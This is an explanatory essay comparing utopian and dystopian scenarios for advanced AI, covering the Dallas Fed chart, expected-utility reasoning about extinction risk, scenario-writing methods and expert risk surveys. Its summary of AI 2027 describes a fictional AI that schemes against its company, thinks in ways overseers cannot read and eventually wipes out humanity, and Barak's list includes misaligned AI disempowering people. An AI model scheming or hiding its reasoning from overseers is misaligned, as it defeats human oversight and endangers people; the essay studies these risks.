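# Utopian and dystopian scenarios for advanced AI, and how many small benefits are weighed against a possible catastrophe

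## What is being compared

Utopian and dystopian scenarios for advanced AI describe the very good and very bad futures that might follow if people build machines at least as capable as themselves. In the good futures, poverty and most disease end, while in the bad ones humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its own affairs. In a middle scenario, AI makes many kinds of work somewhat faster or cheaper, and life otherwise goes on much as before. People debating whether and how fast to develop such systems often compare these futures and ask whether the gains justify the risk.

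In June 2025 Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, drew all of them on one graph. Both work in the research department of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, a regional arm of the US central bank. They wrote in their own names and not the bank's, though most people know the result as the Dallas Fed chart. It tracks US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is the value of everything the country produces in a year divided by its population. From 1870 to 2024 that figure grew by about 1.9 percent a year, through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification and the computer. After 2024 the graph splits into four lines that run towards 2050:

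- an orange line, on which the old trend simply continues;
- a green line, on which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for ten years;
- a red line for a benign "singularity", meaning that AI overtakes human intelligence, improves ever faster and ends up able to produce everything, so that scarcity disappears;
- a purple line for a singularity in which the machines turn malevolent and humanity goes extinct.

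Wynne and Derr consider some of the four lines more plausible than others. They label the red and purple lines "hypothetical" and see "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either, though they note that economists have explored what each would imply. They call the green line more reasonable. Its 0.3 points are the low end of a range from economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, who expected a boost of 0.3 to 3.0 points a year for a decade, with a median of 1.5. The only middle path on the graph therefore uses the most cautious estimate in that range. Even a boost of that size has yet to show up in the national figures. Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.11 percent a year from the debut of ChatGPT to the end of 2025, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?*, compared with a historical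 average of 1.23 percent.

### Three percent, infinity and zero

The green line is easy to reproduce. At 1.9 percent a year an income of 100 grows to 120.7 in ten years; at 2.2 percent it grows to 124.3, which is 3 percent more. After that both paths grow at 1.9 percent again, so the gap is still 3 percent in 2050 and stays there for good. (Some readers of the chart, among them Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, give the boosted rate as 2.1 percent. Rounding may explain the difference; on that figure the gap is 2 percent.)

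Economists call this a gain in the level of income, not in its growth rate. The distinction matters because growth compounds. If growth stayed 0.3 points higher indefinitely, income would be 8 percent above trend by 2050 and about a third above it after a century. The table extends the Goldman range to 2050 in the same way, assuming that extra productivity raises income per person one for one.

| Extra growth, for ten years only | Income per person in 2050 (2024 = 100) | Gap over the trend |
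|---|---|---|
| None | 163 | – |
| 0.3 points a year | 168 | 3% |
| 1.5 points a year | 189 | 16% |
| 3.0 points a year | 218 | 34% |

The old trend alone adds 63 to the starting 100 by 2050, about thirteen times the 5 that AI adds on the green line. Wynne and Derr put the AI gain at "a few thousand dollars" per person in 2050, "not trivial but not earth shattering either". Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* puts it at roughly 2,900 dollars per person and more than a trillion dollars a year for the country. The gain is small per person but very large in total, and much of the later argument is about which measure should count.

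The graph shows a 3 percent gain, a gain with no upper limit, and the loss of everything on the same axes. Comparing outcomes this different requires some vocabulary.

### Scenario, baseline, tail, catastrophe

A scenario is a described course of events, with or without a probability attached. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) present three scenarios without probabilities and do not offer them as predictions. They model AI taking over a growing share of cognitive work, under modest, substantial and extreme assumptions about how fast that happens. In these scenarios, US GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. By contrast, economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave, on average, a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms people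 at most things by 2030.

The difference tends to get lost in retelling. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the AI company whose institute published the paper by Korinek and colleagues. In a 2026 lecture, he cited the paper's extreme scenario while arguing that the singularity had begun. Asianet Newsable then ran the headline *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. The paper presents that outcome only as what would happen if the scenario's assumptions held. Korinek and colleagues also state that their model cannot generate a singularity and that they left out catastrophic risks.

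Gains and losses are measured against a baseline, which is the future without the AI development in question. In the same figures, the extreme scenario's 44 trillion dollars is 43 percent above today's 30.77 trillion but only 32 percent above the baseline, because on these numbers the economy would have grown by about 2 percent a year without AI. Measuring from today's level therefore credits AI with growth that would have happened anyway.

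The Dallas Fed chart is less clear on this point than it looks. Moneywise describes the orange line as trend growth with no AI effect, but Wynne and Derr use it to represent the view that AI is the latest in a long run of technologies that have kept the trend going. If that view is right, a future without AI would lie below the orange line, and AI would be worth something even if the green line never came true. The chart has no line for that future, so it can't be used to measure how much. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, whom Moneywise quotes, pointed out that the chart also has no path on which AI proves "a damp squib", with a burst or deflated bubble and negligible productivity gains.

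The tail is the far end of a distribution, where outcomes are unlikely but have very large effects. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a median forecast of 3.5 percent for annual growth in 2050 in the rapid scenario, with an 80 percent interval from 1.0 to 7.0 percent. That interval leaves out a fifth of the probability. Some respondents wrote that existential risk, social collapse or war could produce extreme results, which a median does not capture.

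Catastrophe here means human extinction or an irreversible loss of comparable scale. The word "irreversible" matters most in that definition. The economist and Australian assistant minister Andrew Leigh draws the line in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). After a depression or a war, output falls and people rebuild. After extinction nobody is left to rebuild. He puts this into the standard formula by which economists add up welfare over time:

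$$W = E\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\, u(c_t)\, S_t \, dt$$

Here c is consumption at time t, u is the well-being people get from it, and ρ is the discount rate on later well-being. E averages the sum over possible outcomes. Leigh added S, which equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 from extinction onwards. An ordinary disaster lowers c for some years, but extinction makes every later term in the sum zero, however rich those years would have been.

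### Weighing two outcomes

The E in that formula stands for an expectation, and the usual method for comparing risky options rests on it. Expected utility is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. Take an invented case. A society can stay as it is, with an income of 100, or adopt a technology that has a 99 percent chance of raising income to 103 and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Score death as zero income, and the technology is worth

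0.99 × 103 + 0.01 × 0 = 101.97,

which beats 100. On this reckoning the society should go ahead. At a 5 percent chance of death the total is 97.85 and it should not.

But this is a calculation in income, and income may not be what matters. Suppose that being alive at today's standard of living is worth 100, being dead is worth 0, and a life with 3 percent more income is worth 101, since most of what makes life worth having was there already. With the same 1 percent risk the technology now comes to 0.99 × 101 = 99.99, slightly less than staying put. Neither the odds nor the incomes have changed, only the scale on which the outcomes are scored, and the verdict has flipped. (The price that people would put on extinction, in terms of lost consumption, is a large question in its own right.)

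The scale matters even more for the red line. If the line rises without limit, and value rises with it, then any chance of that outcome, however small, outweighs every finite loss. Few people would accept that conclusion. They can avoid it by arguing that the line has a limit or that value doesn't keep pace with income.

### What GDP per person misses

Income per person is a particularly bad scale at the two ends of this graph. It is output divided by population, so it is undefined when nobody is alive, and the purple line's drop to the bottom is only a drawing convention. The path towards extinction would not even have to slope downwards. If a catastrophe cut the population from 340 million to 34 million while machines went on producing 30 trillion dollars of goods a year, GDP per person would rise tenfold, from about 88,000 dollars to 880,000.

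The graph also stops in 2050, so it leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. Leigh borrows an image from the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats the value of the future as the area under a curve. An ordinary disaster dents the curve, while extinction removes all the area from that point on.

At the top of the graph, GDP becomes hard to interpret because it values goods at what people pay for them, and in a world without scarcity many prices would fall towards zero. Something like this may already be happening on a small scale. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a paper by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada, summarised in the newsletter Import AI, puts the US AI economy at roughly 250 billion dollars in 2025 and estimates that its quality-adjusted output was growing by about 2,600 percent a year. Revenue grew far more slowly, because the price of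 any given level of AI capability fell almost as fast as output grew. One reader of the newsletter objected that GDP already counts all consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, and asked what value could be missing. The missing value is the difference between what a thing is worth to people and what they pay for it, which tends to grow as prices fall. GDP isn't meant to capture this, since it measures market output. Respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute survey also said that it is unclear whether economic expansion into outer space would count towards US GDP, and that the United States might no longer exist.

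A draft chapter of the international rules for national accounts, from the UN Statistics Division, notes that compilers routinely warn against reading GDP as a measure of well-being, but people do it anyway. The UN's *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026) announces a report by an expert group that wants a dashboard of other measures alongside GDP. In remarks carried by UN India's *GDP up, satisfaction down*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that AI cannot be judged by its effect on GDP alone, because the same technology could raise growth, destroy millions of jobs and produce deadlier weapons.

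### Lines without a model

Richey, a political scientist at Georgia State University, criticizes the chart in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*. He accepts the orange line as serious and the green one as reasonable, but objects that the other two aren't based on a model, a regression, or even a spreadsheet. He calls them "stories with axes" and argues that a central bank that prints them lends its credibility to a myth it should be keeping in check.

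He is right on the facts, and Wynne and Derr nearly concede this by using the word "hypothetical". Nobody should read a date or a slope off the red or purple line, but the possibilities they represent may still deserve weight. These lines have no model behind them, though Leigh's lecture cites several economic models that include extinction. The orange line isn't a model of AI either. It extends a 150-year record in which humanity survived, and any economist alive to study such a record would see survival, however great the danger had been. The record is good evidence that American growth is hard to move from 1.9 percent, but it is very weak evidence about the probability of extinction. "Little empirical evidence" is a reason to be unsure of that probability, but treating it as negligible needs a separate argument.

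### From a graph to a decision

A comparison that can guide a decision has five steps: describing the outcomes, assigning them probabilities, valuing them, adding up the results and choosing. The Dallas Fed chart completes only the first. It describes four futures but leaves a large gap between 3 percent and infinity, where two of the three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues would fall. Its only indication of probability is the word "little". It measures value by GDP per person, which fails as a measure where the stakes are highest.

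It does neither of the two sums the comparison requires. The first adds up outcomes, weighting each by its probability, as in the example above. The second adds up effects across people, which means deciding whether $2,900 a year for each of several hundred million Americans forms a total that can be weighed against their deaths, or the deaths of everyone else.

The four lines are outcomes, so nobody can choose the benign singularity directly. A government or a company can build quickly, build slowly, build only certain kinds of system, or hold off, and each course gives the four outcomes different probabilities.

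## How scenarios of advanced AI are written

The red and purple lines on the Dallas Fed chart come with no explanation of how the world would get from 2024 to either outcome. People in energy planning, demography and environmental policy have long written such explanations, but they have never quite agreed on what a scenario is. *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), a guide from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, uses the word for possible futures, desirable futures and the developments that lead to either.

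In *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), Lena Börjeson and colleagues classify scenario studies by what the user wants to know. Predictive studies are about what will happen, explorative studies about what can happen, and normative studies about how to reach a target someone has already chosen. The judgment about what should happen lies in the choice of target, so the common description of normative studies as being about what should happen is slightly inaccurate.

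FoAM's *scenario methods* lists two variants of each type. A predictive study may be a forecast or a what-if, a prediction that holds only under a stated condition. An explorative study may vary things outside the user's control (external) or the user's own choices (strategic). A normative study may look for a route to the target within existing institutions (preserving) or assume that those institutions must change (transforming).

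The labels matter because each type of scenario fails in a different way. Events can refute a forecast, but they can refute a what-if only if its condition comes true. An explorative scenario fails only if it was impossible or incoherent from the start. A normative scenario fails if its target was bad or its route doesn't lead there. Hybrids are common, as van Notten (2003) observed, and they include most of the well-known AI scenarios.

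### From drivers to a published story

Scenario writers first choose the drivers, the variables they think will decide the outcome. The Dutch public health institute RIVM recommends mapping how the variables affect one another before scanning for trends. For advanced AI, the usual drivers are the supply of computing power, how much AI speeds up AI research, how well developers can control what they build, how quickly firms adopt AI, and how governments behave. The writers then set a value for each driver and work out what would follow. They may do this by extending trends, following a formal procedure or telling a story, the three groups of methods in IZT's *Methods of future and scenario analysis*. After checking that the resulting scenarios are internally consistent, they choose a few to publish.

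The final choice of which scenarios to publish gets less scrutiny than it deserves. Five drivers with three settings each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A consistency check rules out some, but a writer who publishes two or four has probably dropped most of the rest for other reasons, such as length, vividness or the point the writer wants to make. Readers see only the published scenarios and naturally take them for the main possibilities.

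### AI 2027: a forecast in story form

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up AI research. By early 2026, its algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI help. By June 2027 they improve ten times faster, and by September about fifty times. An AI that outdoes the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, and in the darker of the two endings, one that outdoes the best humans at every cognitive task follows that December. China also steals one of the company's models, which makes it harder for anyone to slow down.

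During training, OpenBrain can reward honesty only where it can check the answers, so it ends up with Agent-4, a system that is excellent at research, indifferent to what people want and willing to scheme against the company. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues, and the AIs eventually wipe out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it slows down and rebuilds its systems so that people can follow their reasoning, and humanity survives and grows rich.

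The authors wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, period by period, and they scrapped the draft and started again many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the parts of the main players, and on comments from over 100 readers. They say that they weren't aiming at any particular ending, and the one they reached was the race. They wrote the slowdown afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful way out from roughly the same premises. The two endings therefore don't have the same standing, and the authors never said that they were equally likely. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, calls the race the only realistic path and finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown.

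The title misleads a little too. In a note that they added to the web edition of *AI 2027* in November 2025, the authors explain that 2027 was their modal year, the single likeliest one, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think it more likely than not that nothing happens before 2030. (One of the authors, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman programmer, and in July 2025 the team pushed its median back by a further year and a half.)

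The story depends heavily on the assumption that AIs stop reasoning in readable text and start thinking in long strings of numbers, which people can't follow. The authors concede that if the AIs that first automate research still did most of their thinking in plain, faithful English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more optimistic. They also leave out every future in which automating research proves disappointing.

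*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys methods for imagining the future of AI and lists two weaknesses of fiction that are relevant to AI scenarios: it has to entertain, and nobody holds its writers to account. The first applies to *AI 2027*, which says that the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote its text to make it engaging. *AI 2027* is more accountable than most fiction because it gives dates and figures that anyone can check, and its authors planned to award thousands in prizes for the best rival scenarios.

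Kokotajlo and his co-authors stress that *AI 2027* is a prediction and not a recommendation. The recommendation came in July 2026, when Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted Thomas Larsen, another of the five authors, on a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Under the plan, development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. This is a normative scenario in Börjeson's sense, with a target and a route to it, and a reader can accept either the forecast or the plan without accepting the other.

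### Futures that assume success

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024 to describe what powerful AI might bring if everything goes right. His central guess is that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. The promised results include the "elimination of most cancer" and a "doubling of the human lifespan", as quoted by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Amodei is less sure about politics and work. He sees no strong reason why AI should favour democracy or peace by itself, and he leaves open how people would make a living once machines do everything better.

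Amodei's essay describes what could happen if AI goes well, and its conclusions depend mostly on that condition. He has written at length about the dangers of AI, but here he deliberately sets them aside, which is a reasonable way to work out what is worth having. The essay alone is not enough for an expected-utility calculation, because it describes the value of a good outcome without estimating its probability.

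Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, makes the same assumption and puts growth figures on it. He compares a Tool World, where AI only ever assists people, with an Agent World, where AI can replace them and copy itself. In Tool World output Y depends on capital K, technology A and human labour L:

$$Y = K^{\alpha}\,(A L)^{1-\alpha}$$

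In Agent World the AI agents join the workforce, and each counts for ω human workers:

$$Y = K^{\alpha}\,\big[A\,(L + \omega N)\big]^{1-\alpha}$$

Here α is capital's share of output, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, and N is the number of agents. He lets ω range from 1 to 10, so an agent is always at least as good as a person. N grows with the stock of computing hardware, which gets 15 percent cheaper every year. Agents also do research, which raises A, while in Tool World AI makes human researchers somewhat more productive. He runs 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, each with a different draw of the uncertain values.

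| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Tool World ends up 3 percent ahead of the world without AI, the same gain as on the Dallas Fed's green line. Agent World's economy ends up 3.55 times as large as Tool World's on average, which the report's opening page describes as "nearly four times larger." A few simulations with extreme growth raise that average a lot. The typical result is closer to 1.65 times, which is how much larger an economy would be after twenty years of growth at 4.6 percent instead of 2.0 percent.

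Much of the gap also follows from how the two scenarios are defined. Sytsma himself calls it unsurprising, because he defined Tool World as an economy limited by the size of the human population and Agent World as one without that limit. The size of the gap depends most on how many agents a unit of computing power can run, a value he varies by a factor of 1,000 and classes as "highly speculative".

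Agent World contains no accidents, misaligned agents or unrest over lost jobs. Sytsma acknowledges this and presents the result as an upper bound on the gains. He then asks how much Tool World's unmodelled advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth to make up for the output lost through 2045. The answer is between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, and it is lowest for the planner who dislikes risk most, because the only risk in the model is uncertainty about how fast the economy grows. A cautious planner puts less weight on a small chance of gigantic growth, so he loses less by giving it up. The model leaves out the danger that would make most people cautious about autonomous AI. Sytsma calls the threshold relatively modest and notes that preventing extinction would plausibly be worth far more.

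### Working back from failure

Barak's essay runs in the opposite direction. He supposes that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly and asks what could have led there. Futurists call this backcasting, and they usually do it from a future that somebody wants. Barak finds five overlapping families of causes:

- people use AI for a catastrophic attack, for instance with a biological weapon;
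- misaligned AI disempowers people or harms them on a huge scale;
- a few people take control of a country that used to be a democracy;
- authoritarian states gain power over the democratic ones;
- a "hot mess", in which many lesser troubles combine.

If things do go badly, he guesses it will be the hot mess. In the version he sketches, voters blame AI for job losses, the backlash slows the building of data centres, and companies ration computing power to their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and keeps new models from the public, so the best systems run only inside laboratories and security agencies. China answers with a secret programme. Each side fears what the other has, until one believes it is briefly ahead and is tempted to strike first.

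None of these steps is a catastrophe, and one is a safety measure. Barak makes the general point that a government planning for one of his families of scenarios can make another more likely. For example, restricting access to powerful models may guard against terrorists but give more power to the few people who keep access.

The essay is a limited guide to probabilities. Barak offers only rough guesses, thinks things will more likely than not turn out well, and focuses on the United States. Hot messes are also hard to test, because almost any sad sequence of events would qualify. A separate literature describes people losing influence gradually, without any crisis. Barak's view of *AI 2027* differs considerably from the MIRI commentator's. He finds it more realistic than stories that depend on a sudden leap in ability and can't rule it out, but he thinks it has become less likely and expects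 warning signs along the way.

### AI as a normal technology

In 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology* as an alternative to both utopian and dystopian accounts of AI. Their sense of "normal" includes technologies that changed the world, such as electricity and the internet. They deny that AI is something like a new species that has its own will and develops on its own schedule.

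Narayanan and Kapoor's main assumption is that AI's large effects will arrive over decades. A laboratory advance has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations then have to rearrange themselves around it. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to get much out of electric motors because they had to redesign their factories first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control and spend more of their working time supervising machines. Wynne and Derr drew the orange line on the Dallas Fed chart to represent much the same view.

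*AI as Normal Technology* uses "normal" as a description of today's AI, a prediction and a prescription. Combining them is awkward, because someone might accept the prediction and still want insurance in case it fails. Part of the essay's answer is that resilience, such as better defences against cyberattack, is worth having in almost any future, whereas restricting AI to a few trusted hands would concentrate power and create new weak points. The essay is harder to check against events than *AI 2027* because it has no dated milestones. Its middle path also rests on assumptions, as the extreme scenarios do. If AI could take over research and redesign the factories, the slow adoption of the electric motor would be a poor guide.

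### Rich, safe and rejected

In arguments about AI, calling a future "utopian" means approving of it, and people who agree on every fact about a future can still disagree about whether it is good. The word was less loaded in the older literature. Börjeson and colleagues mention a typology by E. B. Masini in which "utopian" covers both positive and negative futures and indicates only how far they are from the probable.

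In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark lists twelve possible aftermaths of superintelligence. For each he asks, among other things, whether humans still exist and whether they are safe, happy and in control. A scenario can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Under his "benevolent dictator", an AI runs the world by strict rules, everyone is safe and well provided for, and most people think this is a good arrangement. In "1984", a human surveillance state has banned the research that leads to superintelligence, so the machines threaten nobody. In "descendants", AIs replace humanity, but so gently that people regard them as worthy heirs.

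On the Dallas Fed chart, the benevolent dictatorship would fall on the red line, among the best outcomes. Barak would reject it. He writes that a future in which either AI or a small unelected group controls humanity is "not a good future in my books", however well off people are. Someone who cares mainly about suffering and early death could call the same world a triumph. More evidence about AI wouldn't settle the matter, because they agree about what would happen and disagree about whether it is good.

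In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where technology has matured, society is well run and nobody needs to work. He thinks people could also lose their reasons for doing many things outside work. They would have little reason to exercise if a pill made them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their heads. Even parents might find that a robot cares for their children better than they do. Bostrom looks at what would be left, including pleasure, absorbing experience and goals that people set themselves, as they already do in games. He doesn't conclude that such a life would be bad.

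Rudolf and Florence, in an essay on the benefits of AI, are more relaxed about this. They point out that nobody needs the Olympics, and that no parent hangs up a child's finger painting because it is better than a Van Gogh. They accept that hardship is a great source of meaning and that a future without it will be "shallower, in a sense", but they think the trade is well worth making. Their evidence is weaker than their argument. They cite French salons, the Victorian upper class, successful founders in San Francisco and the Burning Man festival as small-scale examples of life without scarcity. But the Victorian upper class had servants, and part of the pleasure of rank is that other people don't have it. Burning Man lasts only a week, and people who attend can go back to their jobs afterwards.

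### Do the extremes hide the middle?

Avin complains that utopias and dystopias take up all the attention. He borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "half pipe of doom" to describe how the discussion swings from one extreme to the other, like a skateboarder on a ramp, and never stays in the middle. He wants more work on the "rich and complex space" in between, preferably by experts and lay people who play through scenarios together.

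Sytsma gives the standard defence of extreme scenarios. He says reality will probably be a mixture of tools and agents, but the extremes are useful because they bound what can happen. Engineers similarly design a bridge for the heaviest load it might carry, not for the average lorry.

The reply holds only if two conditions are met, and neither can be assumed here. First, the published extremes must be the real ones. Sytsma's are the ends of a range of growth rates in a world where nothing goes badly wrong, so they set no limit on losses. Second, the outcomes in between must lie between the extremes in some orderly way. Sytsma's simulations show how that can fail. Growth barely rises where AI agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but where they make up 90 percent or more, Agent World grows over 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045. A half-automated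 economy would therefore be far from halfway between the two worlds. Barak's "hot mess" scenario is a worse case, because its moderate events add up to an outcome beyond the supposed limit.

Extreme scenarios are still useful for testing a policy, provided there are enough of them. A ban on public access to the best models might look excellent in a scenario about terrorists and terrible in one about a coup. Testing it against only one utopia and one dystopia could miss one of those results. Testing against too few scenarios could also miss the weaknesses of a policy that suits only the normal-technology future, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize measures that would help in other futures too.

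### When people act on the story

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can affect the outcome it predicts. Avin thinks the stories available to developers, officials and the public shape how they deal with one another, and therefore which technology they end up with.

Rudolf and Florence fear that dwelling on catastrophe could help to bring it about. They mention that Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, has credited his interest in AI to Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known writer to warn of human extinction from AI. They also suggest a more direct effect, because developers train language models on human writing, including stories about treacherous machines, and a model might draw on those stories when it predicts how an AI behaves. Both ideas are plausible, but Altman's remark doesn't show what he would have done without Yudkowsky's influence, and Rudolf and Florence don't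 measure the effect on language models.

Warnings can also be effective. *The Limits to Growth*, a famous computer study from 1972, projected where population and resource use were heading if little changed. Many readers took this for a prophecy and came to distrust it. In *The field of scenarios*, Goeminne and Mutombo say they think these readers misread the study, and that its main achievement was to start a debate about population, resources and the environment.

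Scenarios like *AI 2027* are meant both to let people check, years later, who was right and to help steer the world towards something better. The second aim can interfere with the first. If governments read the scenario, slow down, and no disaster follows, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the warning worked.

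## How probabilities are attached to scenarios

A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, because detail lowers probability. This follows from the conjunction rule, which holds for any two events A and B:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

The probability that events A and B both happen can't be higher than the probability that A happens, because every future with both events includes A. Adding an arms race, a stolen model or a date to a story therefore can't make it more probable, and may make it less so. Readers often find the more detailed story more likely, though, because the details explain how one event leads to another.

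### The forecasters in Istanbul

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether added detail can make a statement seem more probable. They described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single and outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most of them, 85 percent, chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When another group had to pick a statement to bet on, 56 percent still chose the second.

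Professionals did no better with world affairs. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them working analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their jobs. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would completely suspend relations that year. Both groups used the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. The forecasters therefore rated the two events together more than three times as likely as the suspension alone, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them.

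Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that this design also rules out one excuse. Nobody could have taken the bare event to mean "suspension but no invasion", because the group given the bare event never read about an invasion. But the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a cause that the first group hadn't thought of, in which case the first group's figure was too low and the second group's may have been reasonable. Even then, the estimates depended on how the question described the scenario.

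Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* applies the finding to futurists. He asks how a futurist who predicts an arms race with China knows that it will be China. *AI 2027* includes such a race. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific ones is valuable even when each is unlikely.

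### Ten steps at 80 percent

Suppose that a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of happening. If the steps are independent, so that one tells you nothing about the next, the chance of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11 percent. Ten likely steps make an unlikely story. It is tempting to dismiss any long road to catastrophe on this basis, but there are two good replies.

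First, the steps in most scenarios are correlated. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI research is easy to automate, in which case each step has a 95 percent chance, and a 20 percent chance that it is hard, in which case each step has a 20 percent chance. Each step still has an overall chance of 80 percent (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2), but the chance of all ten is now 48 percent. With other correlations it could be anything from zero to 80 percent. Multiplying the figures is valid only if each is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened, and people don't always estimate them that way.

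The other reply is that many different scenarios can lead to the same outcome. If an outcome has twenty independent routes, each with a 2 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent, even though each route could fairly be called far-fetched on its own. Tversky and Kahneman themselves warned that judging by scenarios makes people overrate an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, and underrate one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, reasons similarly in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He mentions engineered viruses, cyberattacks and chaos spread by talking to people, and adds that there are "countless other ways".

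The reply is sound, but a list of routes to disaster doesn't show how likely each one is, and there are many routes to good outcomes too. The routes to disaster also don't all lead to the same outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the collapse of civilisation from extinction. People live all over the world, and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so even if a process wrecked every major institution, extinction would require some further mechanism to kill the survivors. If the chance of collapse were 20 percent and the chance of extinction after a collapse were 5 percent, the risk of extinction by this route would be 1 percent. The risk of extinction without a prior collapse would be added to that.

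### What experts answer when asked

Since nobody can list all the routes to catastrophe, researchers mostly ask experts for a single overall figure. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has polled people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents, and the main question on catastrophe was how likely future progress in AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5 percent and the mean as 16.2 percent.

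AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. The median answer had doubled to 10 percent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 percent. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers ranged from 1 to 25 percent, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

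In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought AI experts together with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events, and paid them to forecast, argue and try to persuade one another. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3 percent, while the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap.

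| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through human inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% | 18.3% |
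| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts, 2022 | Death of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2.1% | – |

The gap between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates is wide enough to reverse a decision. The hypothetical technology either raises income from 100 to 103 or kills everyone, with death scored as zero. Its expected value is 102.6 at the superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of death, but 99.9 at the experts' 3 percent, slightly less than the 100 from doing nothing.

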